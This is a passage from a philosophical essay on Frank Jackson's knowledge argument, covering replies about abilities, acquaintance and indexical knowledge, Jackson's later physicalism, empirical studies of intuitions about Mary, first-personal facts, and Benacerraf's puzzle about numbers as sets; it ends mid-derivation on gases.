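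The contrast with Nagel is less sharp than Jackson makes it. Nagel was also concerned with the specific character of an experience, not its privacy. They differ more clearly in their conclusions, since only Jackson infers that physicalism is false. To do so, he must also assume that Mary could learn everything physical from her television.

### Whether she would learn anything

Daniel Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything. If her captors tried to trick her by greeting her with a blue banana, Dennett thinks she would notice at once that it was the wrong colour, although many people would expect her to take its colour for yellow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that she could scan her own brain, find it in the state that she knows accompanies seeing blue, and conclude that someone is tricking her. On this view, people think that Mary learns something because they underestimate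 how much she would know.

Mary uses the scanner after she has seen the banana, and this order matters. She can then connect the colour in front of her with the word "blue", and so with everything she has read about blue. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in doing so she forms a new concept and many new beliefs that involve it, so her earlier knowledge was incomplete. To show that she learns nothing, Dennett needs a Mary who can work out in her room how blue will look. He later tried to provide one in the form of a robot.

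Marianna could also use a scanner to compare her brain's response to each slide with other people's responses to the sky, and so pick out the blue slide without going outside. She would have to assume that people in the same brain state have the same experience, but a physicalist will accept that. So once she has the concepts, she may be able to work out everything else from her physical knowledge. This helps physicalists who think Mary only comes to know an old fact under a new concept, but not Dennett, who thinks she lacked nothing.

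A more cautious objection, from Daniel Stoljar, is that we can't tell whether Mary could deduce how red looks, because we may be ignorant of some of the physical facts that would let her do so. Tom McClelland adds that we should not accept the argument unless its defenders have some other reason to think that a completed science would not entail how red looks, in which case they don't need the thought experiment.

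Most philosophers who discuss Dennett's claim that Mary could work out from the physical facts how red looks simply doubt it. One possible reason is that if she could, it seems that Nagel's Martian scientist, who cannot see, could do so too. This is harder to believe, since Mary at least knows black, white and grey. The comparison does not prove that the deduction is impossible.

### Abilities

David Lewis accepts that Mary gains something but denies that she learns a fact. In his 1983 postscript to *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, he first states his opponents' case as strongly as he can, using the yeast spread Vegemite. If you have never tasted it, you can't learn what it is like from any amount of physical information, but you can by tasting it. Tasting it therefore seems to give you *phenomenal information* that physicalists have overlooked.

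Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, argues that what you gain from a new experience is the ability to remember, imagine and recognise it. Laurence Nemirow had proposed a similar view in 1980, and philosophers now call it the *ability hypothesis*. Lewis's reasoning depends on a special sense of "information", which Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, says is easy to miss. Gaining information in this sense means ruling out open possibilities. If physicalism is true, Mary has none left to rule out about how people see red, because she already has all the physical facts. Physicalists therefore have to reject phenomenal information. Lewis thinks they lose nothing by rejecting it, because Mary's new abilities explain everything phenomenal information was supposed to explain.

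The hypothesis also explains why lectures do not help Mary. People don't learn to use chopsticks, wiggle their ears or ride a bicycle by attending lectures, and no one concludes that cycling involves nonphysical facts. Lewis, Nemirow and a third defender, Hugh Mellor, favour these comparisons.

Jackson agrees that Mary gains abilities but thinks she also gains knowledge about other people. Suppose she once heard a lecture in her room on scepticism about other minds. On her release, she sees a tomato and decides she now knows more about what other people experience when they look at one. Then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising wildly from a single case, her own. Eventually she decides that she does know. Jackson argues that she was wavering over whether she had learned a fact about others, since her abilities stayed the same throughout.

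Lewis could answer that Mary knows other people's brains respond to tomatoes just as hers now does. If physicalism is true, their experiences are like hers, and she could conclude this from her new experience and what she already knew. Someone who still doubts that their experiences are like hers is doubting whether the physical facts fix experience. A physicalist need not think that Mary resolves this doubt by learning a further fact about others. But this answer works only for people who already accept physicalism, and Jackson wanted to persuade those who were undecided.

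Other critics look for cases in which a person has either the abilities or the knowledge but not both. Earl Conee describes Martha, who is very good at visualising a shade that lies between two shades she has seen. Someone tells her that cherry red is midway between burgundy and fire red. She can now imagine cherry red, but Conee says she does not know what it is like to see it until she actually imagines it. Conversely, someone with no capacity to imagine colours would know what seeing green is like while staring at something green. These examples are reasonably convincing against the claim that knowing what an experience is like is the same as being able to imagine it. A defender could still say that Martha does know, and has not yet used her knowledge.

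Coleman (2009), in *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, thinks such disputes have become a clash of intuitions and tries a different approach. Even if Mary's new knowledge consists of abilities like riding a bicycle, it would show that she learns no fact only if people acquire such abilities without learning any facts. Coleman argues that the comparisons do not settle whether they do, because the skills themselves depend on knowing how something feels.

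Beginners on a bicycle fall off because they lose their balance. They could check their balance by watching whether the horizon is level, but then they would not notice obstacles. Instead, they learn to match certain feelings with certain states of the bicycle, so that they can feel whether they are upright or about to fall. People learning to use chopsticks similarly get used to how the sticks feel when held correctly. Coleman argues that even ear-wiggling, which may seem like something one either can or cannot do, is learned this way, since skilled wigglers practise in front of a mirror until they know from the feeling alone what their ears are doing.

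If this is right, no one can learn to cycle from books, and Mary cannot learn from them how red looks, because in both cases the learner has not yet had the necessary experiences. To decide whether cyclists learn a new fact about how balancing feels, we must first decide whether Mary learns one about how red looks, so the comparison cannot settle the question about Mary as it was meant to.

The objection is weakest in claiming that people have to notice these feelings. A cyclist's brain might use signals from the inner ear and muscles to keep balance without the cyclist attending to how anything feels. Coleman allows that a robot could ride a bicycle without any experience, but sets the robot aside because Mary's abilities are human ones. That does not show that human beings learn to balance by monitoring their feelings, and whether they do is partly a question for psychologists. The objection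 is more secure in a limited form. Defenders of the ability hypothesis need an argument that Mary gains her abilities without any new factual knowledge, and listing other skills that nobody learns from books does not provide one.

### Acquaintance

Someone who has read a great deal about Lisbon gets to know the city first-hand by visiting it, and might do so without learning anything that was not in the guidebook. Conee thinks something similar happens to Mary when she first sees colour. He treats *acquaintance* as a third kind of knowledge, besides knowing facts and knowing how to do things. It requires being aware of something in the most direct way possible, which for a quality of experience means having the experience. On this view, Mary could already know everything about the quality, including when other people experience it, without being acquainted with it.

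Churchland had used a similar distinction to accuse Jackson of an elementary equivocation. As Churchland states the argument, Mary knows everything about brain states and does not know everything about sensations, so sensations cannot be brain states. The conclusion does not follow, because "knows" means knowledge by description in the first premise and something like acquaintance in the second. Jackson agrees that this is a poor argument but denies that it is his. His premise is that Mary knows everything *physical*, and if brain states have qualia, she does not know everything about them. He asks whether everything physical is all there is to know, however she comes to know it.

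This answers the charge of a simple equivocation but not Conee's view, which is that Mary already had all the facts and gains only acquaintance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds an ambiguity in that view. If "acquaintance" just means having the experience, then everyone agrees that Mary becomes acquainted with red when she leaves, but this doesn't tell us what she learns. If it means a kind of knowledge, we still need a reason to think it contains no facts. Crane makes the same demand of both Lewis and Conee. Someone can gain an ability or an acquaintance and learn a fact at the same time, so a physicalist has to show that Mary gains nothing else. Crane finds that most do not explicitly try to show this, though Lewis does.

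The comparison with the city suggests why it would be difficult. A visitor to Lisbon usually learns facts that are missing from the guidebook, such as how steep the streets look from the river. We can suppose that a perfect guidebook would have included them, but the two sides disagree about whether a perfect textbook could have told Mary how red looks.

### Lectures on ectoplasm

Churchland also objected that the argument proves too much. If a dualist lectured Mary over her television on the laws of "ectoplasm" and told her all about qualia, she would still seem to learn something on leaving the room. So if the argument refutes physicalism, it should refute dualism as well.

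Jackson replies that the two cases are not parallel. Black-and-white lectures could tell Mary some things about qualia, for instance that the quale for yellow differs from the quale for blue almost as much as white differs from black. But dualists have no reason to think the lectures could tell her everything about qualia. The lectures could plausibly cover the whole physical story, however, because learning physics does not require a colour television.

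This is a good answer, but it relies on the assumption that lectures can convey every physical fact. Torin Alter, who has defended the argument in other respects, pointed out in 1998 that no one had shown this. A physicalist could say that the look of red is a physical property that people can fully understand only by seeing red. Crane accepts that Mary learns a fact and concludes only that some factual knowledge requires certain experiences, which is compatible with both physicalism and dualism. On that reading, Mary's case refutes the view that an objective description could be complete, but not physicalism. Nagel's stricter use of "physical", on which anything physical must be objective, would rule this position out.

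### Jackson changes his mind

In 1982, Jackson was an *epiphenomenalist*, meaning he thought qualia have no effects on the physical world. On this view, a brain event causes both the hurtfulness of a pain and the cry that follows it, and the hurtfulness does not cause the cry. He compared this to a Western in which John Wayne's head moves just after Lee Marvin's fist does. The fist on the screen seems to move the head, but the film and the projector cause both images.

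Jackson told Garvey that he came to regard this defence as "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common sense". If qualia had no physical effects, they could not have caused him to write that physicalists leave them out.

In *Postscript on Qualia* (1998), Jackson develops this worry into an argument. Seeing red affects people physically and leaves a memory trace, which is why they still know how red looks when they are not seeing it. A false trace would work just as well, so he now thinks it was always a mistake to say that people must have seen red to know what seeing it is like. He then proposes, as a rough rule, that we should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. Since purely physical causes explain how Mary comes to know what seeing red is like, she should not conclude that she has discovered anything nonphysical.

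Jackson had always said that physicalists must hold that Mary could deduce how red looks. When he became a physicalist, he had to accept this himself, and he explains it by comparing colour with motion. According to the *at-at theory*, motion is nothing more than being at different places at different times. If so, we can deduce everything about a car's motion from where it is at every moment. If the car covers 20 metres in a second, its average speed over that second is 20 metres per second, and its positions over shorter and shorter intervals give its speed at any moment.

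But Jackson regards the at-at theory as a claim about our world, not about the meaning of "motion". In another world, objects might have an intrinsic property that explained why they were in different places at different times. That property would be motion, and we could not deduce everything about it from a list of positions. He thinks the same is true of qualia. In our world, someone could in principle deduce the redness of red from a full physical description, though there may be other worlds where nobody could.

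The comparison explains how the deduction could be possible, but not how to do it. Anyone can calculate the car's speed, but no one has worked out from physics how red looks. Jackson thinks that physicalism is true and that it requires the deduction to be possible, so he infers that it is. Physicalists who think that the physical facts can determine experience even if no one can derive it from them will accept his argument about causes but reject this inference.

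If Mary could have deduced everything, Jackson needs to explain why she seems to learn something that goes beyond the physical. He argues that we usually acquire information about relations and functions slowly. A traveller who lands in Chicago and wants to know whether the weather is typical for the time of year has to collect a good deal of data. We can see at a glance that something is round, but it takes longer to find out that it is the second largest object in the room. Jackson now thinks sensory experience is an exception. It represents things as being a certain way by giving us complicated information about relations and functions all at once. Because we get this information so easily, it seems to be about an intrinsic property, just as information about roundness is. But it obviously isn't about an intrinsic physical property, so it seems to be about something beyond the physical.

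In the interview with Garvey, Jackson wavers between two accounts of what we represent when a rose looks red to us. On the first, we represent something that isn't there, and colour is an illusion. On the second, we represent the rose as strikingly similar to blood, strikingly different from the sky, closer to pink things than to black ones, and so on. Physicists would then have to find out which properties of surfaces, if any, stand in these relations.

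Both accounts have difficulties. Crane objects that the knowledge argument needs only one kind of experience, and that even if colours are illusions, it is barely credible that pain is. The account in terms of similarities avoids this objection, but Mary knew all these similarities before she left, just as a woman blind from birth could memorise a chart of how colours resemble one another. Neither seems to have known how red looks as a result. Jackson would reply that he has explained this impression away. In a 2003 paper he agrees with Lewis and Nemirow that Mary gains only abilities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear why his theory should lead him to this view, since he could have denied that she learns anything.

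### What other people say about Mary

Philosophers on both sides rely on how obvious it seems that Mary would learn something. Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022), in *Who knows what Mary knew?*, tested this by giving a version of the story to members of the general US population. Of the respondents, 82.1% thought that Mary does not know what it is like to see red before she sees it. The result held across demographic groups.

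So people other than philosophers share the intuition. But it supports only the part of the argument that few philosophers dispute, which is that Mary does not know what seeing red is like until she sees it. Lewis and Nemirow accept this but deny that she lacks a fact. Someone who says that she "does not know" could agree or disagree with them about that.

The psychologist Iris Berent (2023) investigated the source of the intuition in *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology*. Berent proposes that people tend to think of knowledge as ethereal and of a person's essence as located in the body. Seeing involves the eyes, so it seems bodily, and a bodily change seems to affect who someone really is. On this account, Mary's first sight of red strikes people as momentous because it seems more physical than her earlier knowledge. Berent argues that if people were responding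 to something nonphysical about it, they should consider it less likely to show up in the brain.

Berent recruited adults online and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how transformative an experience was and how likely it was to show up in a brain scan. One experiment compared Mary with Jack, a billiards player who has a perfect feel for how balls move and then takes a physics course. Another used Susan, a painter of roses who learns the science of colour. In two more, Mary saw her first red rose either plainly or in a flash too brief for her to notice.

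| Mary consciously seeing red, compared with | People analysed | Difference in "transformative" ratings, in standard deviations | Correlation between "transformative" and brain ratings for Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack learning physics | 25 | 1.21 | 0.36 |
| Susan learning colour science | 57 | 2.17 | 0.48 |
| Mary seeing red without noticing | 29 | 1.05 | 0.51 |
| The same, repeated | 56 | 1.24 | 0.63 |

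In every comparison, participants considered Mary's conscious experience more transformative. They also thought it more likely to show up in her brain than her earlier expertise or the unnoticed flash. Ratings on the two scales were correlated, though the correlation was not statistically significant in the comparison with Jack. When Berent repeated the experiment with the unnoticed flash, participants also judged whether various mental traits would survive in a copy of someone's body or in an afterlife. They thought traits about knowledge and belief were less likely than others to appear in the copy and more likely to appear in the afterlife.

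Berent (2024), in *Consciousness isn't "hard"*, concludes that people regard Mary's new experience as physical, so their intuitions about her cannot be evidence that it is non-physical. This does not follow from their ratings of whether the experience would show up in a brain scan. When Jackson was a dualist, he believed that brain events cause qualia, so he too would have expected Mary's first sight of red to show up in a scan. Mary could have predicted the scan herself, but Jackson denied that the prediction would tell her how red looks. Berent did not ask about that.

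"Transformative" is also a poor substitute for "learning a fact", because a first parachute jump might transform someone without teaching them anything about parachutes. It would be more useful to ask people whether Mary learns something about what others had been experiencing, and whether she could have worked it out before she left the room.

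## The lost reader and the two gods: knowing who and where one is

Mary's ignorance concerns a quality she has never experienced. People can also lack knowledge that no description supplies when every sight and sound around them is familiar. In *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977), the philosopher John Perry described Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads and believes a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he still does not know who or where he is. He finds out only when he is ready to say that he is Rudolf Lingens and that this place is aisle five, floor six, of the Main Library.

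"I" and "this place" are *indexicals*, expressions whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. An autobiography would not help Lingens either, even if it opened with "I am Rudolf Lingens", because he would take "I" to mean whoever wrote the book.

Knowledge of this kind affects what people do. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. When he realised that he was the shopper, he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would not have stopped him unless he also believed that he was John Perry, and that belief is itself indexical. A longer description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi", has the same problem. It also might not fit him, if he had forgotten that he had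 shaved and gone to a different shop, yet he would still be right that he was making a mess.

Gottlob Frege, the German logician, held that each of us thinks of himself in a way that nobody else can grasp. Lingens would then be missing a truth available only to him. Perry objects that the same reasoning applies to "now". A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon may still be sitting in his office at noon because he has lost track of time. To explain what he is missing, Frege would need thoughts that people can grasp only at one particular moment. Perry prefers to separate what people think from how they think it. If two hikers each think "A bear is about to attack me", they think different things but both curl up in a ball. If both think that the bear is about to attack the first hiker, they think the same thing, but the first curls up and the second runs for help.

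### Two gods who know every proposition

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argues that a better library would not solve Lingens's problem. He imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If they found out, they would know more than before, but they would not have learned another true proposition.

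Lewis suggests that the gods might see every part of their world equally well, and so be unable to tell which perspective they are seeing it from. This is a reply to the natural objection that a god would notice a thunderbolt in his own hand. Such gods are hard to imagine, but Lewis's argument requires only that they be possible.

His solution depends on two definitions. A proposition is a set of possible worlds, namely those where it is true. A property is a set of possible beings, namely those that have it. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. In general, if w(x) is the world that x lives in, believing a proposition p amounts to ascribing to oneself the property

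{x : w(x) is in p}.

Two inhabitants of the same world have the same w(x), so either both have this property or neither does. Only one of the gods lives on the tallest mountain, so the property of living there corresponds to no proposition. A god who found out that he lived there would ascribe a new property to himself without ruling out any world. Lewis calls such knowledge *de se*, meaning about oneself.

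Lingens has an advantage over the gods, because he can tell what he is looking at. His books might convince him that only Rudolf Lingens, in aisle five, has that view. He could then work out who he is, but he would have to start from a belief about himself, namely that he has this view.

The facts about the two gods' world determine which god lives where, but neither god can derive "I live on the tallest mountain" from them. Chalmers and Jackson allowed for this by adding a statement of who one is, and what time it is, to the physical premises. So being unable to derive a truth from the physical description does not by itself show that the description has left out part of the world.

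This kind of ignorance also differs from not knowing that the morning star is the evening star, something one can learn by studying more astronomy. In *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, Torre and Weber argue against the increasingly influential view that the two kinds of ignorance are the same. They point out that objective information alone cannot resolve cases like Lingens's.

### Maps, markers, left and right

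Perry (2001), in *Knowledge, Possibility, and Consciousness*, imagines Gary, who has memorised an accurate road map but has spent a month in a windowless hut in western Wyoming. The hut is across the road from Little America, a petrol station famous for its number of pumps. Gary knows that Salt Lake City is southwest of Little America. When he escapes and sees the pumps, he realises that this place is Little America, and infers that Salt Lake City is southwest of this place.

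A map on a signpost, with a dot marked "you are here", might have helped the lost reader. The dot is informative only because the map is fixed to that spot. If someone unscrews the map and takes it to Nebraska, the roads and towns on it are still correct, but the dot is wrong. Adding more roads and towns would never show where the person reading the map is.

Once people know where they stand, they can convert their descriptions exactly. Suppose Ben stands 10 metres in front of Ana, facing her. A fountain 4 metres ahead of Ana and 3 metres to her left is 6 metres ahead of Ben and 3 metres to his right. More generally, let an object be f metres ahead of Ana and l metres to her left, counting distances behind her or to her right as negative. If Ben is p metres ahead of her and q metres to her left, and faces a direction θ degrees anticlockwise from hers, the object is

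- (f − p) cos θ + (l − q) sin θ metres ahead of Ben, and
- (l − q) cos θ − (f − p) sin θ metres to his left.

In the example, p is 10, q is 0 and θ is 180 degrees, which gives 6 metres ahead and −3 metres to the left. Ana can use the rule without having stood where Ben stands, and Ben can reverse it without losing any information. A third person with a map could calculate both descriptions. Physicists sometimes convert between perspectives in a similar way. Adlam (2024), in *Moderate Physical Perspectivalism*, discusses a method for quantum systems that converts a description from one reference frame into one that favours no frame, and then into a description from a second frame.

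The rule works because both descriptions consist of distances and directions in the same space. But a person with amnesia cannot use it to work out whether she is Ana or Ben.

### Whether Mary is lost

Perry thinks Mary's case is like Gary's. In his version, Mary first sees colours on patterned wallpaper and, like Marianna, has no clue to which is which. She calls one of them "wow". It is red, so she now has two concepts of the experience of seeing red, one from her books and one from the wallpaper, but she doesn't know that they are concepts of the same experience. She finds out when she goes outside and sees tomatoes and fire hydrants.

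Perry compares this to clipping a calendar page to a journal page because both concern the same day. Clipping them together adds no information about the day, but it makes the combined record's accuracy depend on both pages being about the same day. Perry calls such conditions on how a belief's own components must relate to the world the belief's *reflexive content*. He thinks Mary could learn that her two concepts refer to the same experience, but that the knowledge argument assumes whatever she learns must be a further truth about the experience itself.

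In a review of the book, Gertler (2002) finds a tension in this position. Perry refuses to identify experiences with functional states partly because nobody can define an experience in functional terms. But nobody can define one in terms of brain states either, and Perry thinks experiences are brain states. He needs to explain why the missing definition is a problem only for the functional view.

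The philosopher Jenann Ismael makes a similar proposal. According to Closer to Truth's *Ismael's Reflexive Representation and Situated Self*, she compares learning what an experience is like to finding "here" on a map that already shows everything. She later added that a conscious state can both represent a tomato as red and serve as a sample of what seeing red is like, so that the person having it can think "this experience is such-and-such a brain state". Ismael does not claim to explain why experience exists. She thinks that a system, even an artificial one, could represent its own states without being conscious.

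Chalmers (2004), in *Imagination, Indexicality, and Intensions*, argues that Mary's ignorance differs from not knowing who or where one is. Suppose he knows all the physical facts but not whether he is in Australia or the United States, because each country contains someone just like him. An outside observer with the same physical knowledge knows that one of them is in Australia and the other in the United States, and has nothing left to find out about their situation. But an observer who knows all the physical facts about Mary may still have no idea what it will be like for her to see red. And even if Mary has every marker she might want, including "you are here", "now is here", and "this is here" with arrows pointing to states of her own brain, she still won't know what it is like to see red.

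A defender could reply that the observer is ignorant because he has never seen red either, so his position matters too. But the position he lacks is one in Nagel's sense, a type of point of view that many people can share. Anyone with normal colour vision can occupy it by looking at a tomato, without becoming Mary, so reaching it is different from learning who one is.

Chalmers also objects that "this experience" does not capture what Mary learns. If Jill shows Jack her favourite shape, he can think "Jill's favourite shape is this", but he can also think that it is a circle. Mary can likewise think "red things cause this experience", but she also has a concept of what the experience is like, and that concept would have been different if someone had shown her green. Perry accepted the distinction in his reply, and said Mary learns that this experience is the experience of seeing red. Chalmers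 agrees that she learns this, but thinks the crucial discovery is that seeing red is the experience she associates with "wow".

Chalmers seems right that indexicals alone cannot explain Mary's case. Perry could still keep the idea of two unconnected concepts of one experience, but he would have to explain why Mary can acquire one of them only by seeing red. Howell (2007), in *The Knowledge Argument and Objectivity*, argues that the indexical reply becomes a version of the claim that Mary gains acquaintance.

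Jackson had already set such knowledge aside when he discussed Fred. In a footnote, he identifies Fred's knowledge that he himself is seeing the extra colour with Lewis's knowledge *de se*. Lingens lacks only this kind of knowledge, since he may know what red looks like.

### First-personal facts

On Lewis's account, the gods have overlooked no fact about their world. Some philosophers disagree. List (2024), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, quotes a 1965 passage in which Nagel imagines describing the whole world without indexicals, including everything that Thomas Nagel thinks and feels. The description still seems to omit the fact "that I am Thomas Nagel".

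List argues that anyone who accepts such facts has to give up one of four plausible claims:

- First-person realism: every conscious subject has some first-personal facts.
- Non-solipsism: there are at least two conscious subjects.
- Non-fragmentation: the facts that make up a world never conflict with one another.
- One world: there is only a single world, which everyone shares.

Suppose List's complete conscious state at some moment is X and his reader's is Y. "I am in state X" is then a fact for List, and "I am in state Y" is a fact for the reader. No subject could be in both states at once, so these facts cannot both hold. Either one world contains conflicting facts, or each subject has a separate world. "Christian List is in state X" and "his reader is in state Y" do not conflict, but they are third-personal.

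One objection is that when List says "I am in state X", he is just reporting the fact that Christian List is in state X. List answers that first-personal facts change when we move from his perspective to his reader's, while third-personal facts stay the same. The third-personal facts therefore do not determine the first-personal ones, so the two cannot be identical.

DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, acknowledge that most philosophers reject this. On the mainstream view, the difference between first and third person lies in language and thought, and the facts themselves have no perspective. Perry's hikers help show why the difference still matters, since people act according to how they think of a fact. List's reply also faces a difficulty. "It is raining here" may be true in Bergen and false in Cairo, but few people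 conclude that reality contains conflicting facts about "here", so someone who believes in first-personal facts has to explain why "I" is special. The best answer is probably that every experience is someone's experience, whereas rain does not depend on anyone calling a place "here".

Even if List is right, his first-personal facts are not what Mary was missing. His third-personal facts already include which conscious state each person is in, and Nagel's description included everyone's sensations. Someone could know all of this and still not know which person she was. The argument is therefore as much a problem for dualists as for physicalists. DeBrota and List point out that Chalmers, who adds nonphysical properties to the world, still describes that world impersonally.

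They also claim that quantum mechanics presents a parallel problem. Two particles from a common source fly far apart. Alice measures one and Bob measures the other, each choosing between two measurements. In 1964, the physicist John Bell proved that the correlations between their results must stay within certain limits if three assumptions hold. *Locality* means that, given any hidden variables, results in one place do not depend on distant choices or results. *Measurement independence* means that the choices are independent of each other and of the particles. *Realism* means that the results correspond to objective facts. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations beyond those limits, so at least one assumption is false.

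DeBrota and List divide realism into a basic claim, that results correspond to facts of some kind, and three further claims about what facts are like. These are one world, non-fragmentation and *non-relationalism*, which says that facts hold outright and not merely relative to something. Anyone who keeps locality, measurement independence, the basic claim and more than one observer must give up one of the three. DeBrota and List argue that believers in first-personal facts have the same options.

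| Claim given up | For consciousness | For quantum mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Non-relationalism | First-personal facts hold only relative to a subject | Results hold only relative to a physical system |
| Non-fragmentation | One world contains conflicting first-personal facts | Reality is coherent locally but not as a whole |
| One world | Each subject has a separate subjective world | Each observer has a separate world |

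DeBrota and List suggest only that giving up objectivism looks less arbitrary if physics also creates pressure to do so, not that either subject explains the other. This is modest support at best, because many physicists would sooner give up locality. The parallel also fails for the least radical option. Relational quantum mechanics takes this option, and it allows any physical system, conscious or not, to be the observer. But DeBrota and List doubt that the option works for consciousness. It is true for everyone that List sees a beige screen relative to his own perspective, so this is no longer a first-personal fact.

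### A conversion rule for experience

If first-person and third-person descriptions were related like Ana's and Ben's, there would be a rule for converting one into the other. Nir Lahav and Zachariah Neemeh propose such a theory in *A Relativistic Theory of Consciousness* (2022), which compares consciousness to velocity. A cup on a train is at rest for a passenger but moves at 30 metres per second for someone on the platform, and both are right. Lahav and Neemeh argue that whether a system has conscious experience similarly depends on the observer's frame of reference. In their view, the experience is observable in the system's own frame but not from outside, and both observers describe the same underlying reality. They offer a mathematical formalism, modelled on relativity in physics, to connect the two descriptions.

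Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, denies that any such rule exists. Love accepts that physical states may be relative to a perspective, but points out that the laws relating these perspectives are ordinary third-person science and are not themselves stated from any perspective. Love holds that, in principle, no comparable law can lead from a description of neurons to an experience. Love gives little argument for this claim, and the fact that nobody has found such a law does not show that there can't be one.

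The cup shows what a rule would have to achieve. Both observers measure its speed in metres per second, so the person on the platform can subtract the speed of the train and fully understand the answer. Whether a rule could do the same for experience depends on what kind of answer one wants. Researchers might find a rule that uses measurements of someone's brain to predict which colours will look most alike to her, and they could check it against her reports. Mary could use that rule from inside her room. But a rule for how red looks would have to give its answer in some form. If the answer were the word "red", Mary would understand it no better than before, and if it were a red sample, she would have to look at it.

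## Arithmetic and set theory: translating between formal systems

Ana and Ben can convert their descriptions exactly, because both describe the fountain by distances and directions. The proponent of the two discontinuities instead compares experience to a pair of mathematical systems that start from different basic terms, where a statement may be derivable without being directly translatable. Logicians have studied such pairs closely, so this comparison is easier to check than most in the philosophy of mind. The best-known pair is arithmetic and set theory, where translation succeeds.

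### Numbers as sets

A *primitive* is a term that a theory uses without defining it. The primitives of arithmetic are 0, addition, multiplication and "the successor of", which takes each number to the next. Set theory needs only one primitive, membership, written "x ∈ y" (x is a member of the set y), and its axioms contain no terms for numbers.

The usual translation, which the mathematician John von Neumann introduced, replaces 0 with the empty set, ∅. It replaces the successor of n with the set that contains everything in n and also n itself. The first few numbers are then:

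- 0 = ∅
- 1 = {∅}
- 2 = {∅, {∅}}
- 3 = {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}

As Steinhart, in *Why Numbers are Sets*, proves, each number is now the set of all smaller numbers. "Is less than" therefore becomes "is a member of", and "2 is less than 3" becomes

{∅, {∅}} ∈ {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}.

This is true, since the set on the left is the last of the three members listed on the right. The braces and the symbol ∅ are only abbreviations, and one can remove them as follows:

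- Zero(x): nothing is a member of x.
- One(x): the members of x are exactly the things u such that Zero(u).
- Two(x): the members of x are exactly the things u such that Zero(u) or One(u).
- Three(x): the members of x are exactly the things u such that Zero(u), One(u) or Two(u).

In full, "2 is less than 3" means that there are an x and a y such that Two(x), Three(y) and x ∈ y. Membership is the only non-logical term left. The axioms of set theory guarantee that some x satisfies Two and some y satisfies Three, and by the last definition any such x is a member of y.

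Addition is a little harder to translate. In arithmetic, m + 0 is m, and m plus the successor of n is the successor of m + n. In set theory, one can turn these two rules into a single definition. The sum m + n is k if there is a function f such that f(0) = m, f of the successor of any i is the successor of f(i), and f(n) = k. For 2 + 1, this gives f(0) = 2 and f(1) = 3, so the sum is 3. Functions are sets, so the definition uses only membership. Multiplication can be defined similarly. The axioms of arithmetic then become theorems about sets, and so does everything that follows from them.

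So a difference in primitives does not by itself prevent translation, or even make the second vocabulary hard to learn. In *What Numbers Could Not Be*, Benacerraf (1965) imagines a boy called Ernie whose parents teach him set theory before he has heard of numbers. To teach him arithmetic, they only have to tell him which sets other people call 1, 2 and 3, which relation other people call "less than", and how to use these sets for counting. He learns new names for what he already knew. If experience were related to the brain in this way, a lecturer could tell Mary over her black-and-white television which brain state was the experience of red, and she would have nothing left to learn.

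### Whether 1 is a member of 3

Ernie's friend Johnny has learned a different translation, from the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. In this translation, the successor of n is {n}, the set whose only member is n. Johnny's 1 is the same as Ernie's, but his 2 is {{∅}} and his 3 is {{{∅}}}. He cannot translate "less than" as "is a member of", so he counts m as less than n if he can get from n to m by going one or more times from a set to its member. He and Ernie prove the same laws of arithmetic and get the same answer to every sum.

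| Question | Ernie | Johnny |
|---|---|---|
| Is 2 less than 3? | Yes | Yes |
| Is 1 a member of 3? | Yes | No |
| How many members does 17 have? | 17 | 1 |

The boys ask people who have used numbers all their lives to settle the last two questions, and get blank stares. Benacerraf argues that this is the right response. If 3 is a set, it must be some particular set. But both translations account for everything people know about numbers and do with them, so nothing could show that only one is correct. He finds it absurd to suppose that one is correct anyway, and concludes that numbers are not sets.

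Several authors have replied that one translation is better. In *Breaking the Tie* (2023), Avron and Grabmayr argue from mathematical practice that von Neumann's version is superior to Zermelo's, and Steinhart lists the standard reasons for adopting it, including that it extends smoothly to infinite numbers. These are good reasons to use von Neumann's sets, but it is less clear that they show what "3" has always referred to, because people were counting long before anyone had a theory of sets.

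A translation can turn every truth of arithmetic into a truth about sets and still leave open what the numbers are. Similarly, researchers might match all the similarities among a person's colour experiences to similarities among her brain states, then find a second matching that worked just as well, as in the old puzzle about people whose colours are inverted. Mathematicians lose nothing by ignoring whether 1 is a member of 3, and Benacerraf regards any answer as superfluous. But the colour matchings would leave open how red looks, which is exactly what Mary wanted to know.

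### Words that a theory does not contain

Ernie could not have worked out from set theory alone that other people call a certain set "3". In general, if a theory never mentions a term P, it proves about P only what it would prove about any formula put in P's place.

Suppose the theory is a complete physiology of vision, stated in terms of cells, signals and wavelengths, and P(x) means "something looks red to x". If there were a formal proof from this theory that something looks red to Ann, we could replace P(x) throughout the proof with "x is not identical to x". The axioms would stay the same, since P does not occur in them, and each logical step would still be valid. The last line would say that Ann is not identical to herself, so the theory would be inconsistent. A consistent physiology that doesn't mention looking red can therefore prove only trivialities about it, for example that if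 something looks red to Ann, then something looks red to someone.

Going further requires bridge principles, which are central to Ernest Nagel's 1961 account of reduction. (He is not Thomas Nagel, who wrote "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?") On this account, scientists reduce one theory to another by deducing the first from the second together with suitable bridge principles. Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, defends a version in which reduction is deduction with the help of definitions.

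Gases provide the standard example. By treating a simple gas as a swarm of tiny colliding particles, physicists can derive

pV = ⅔NE,

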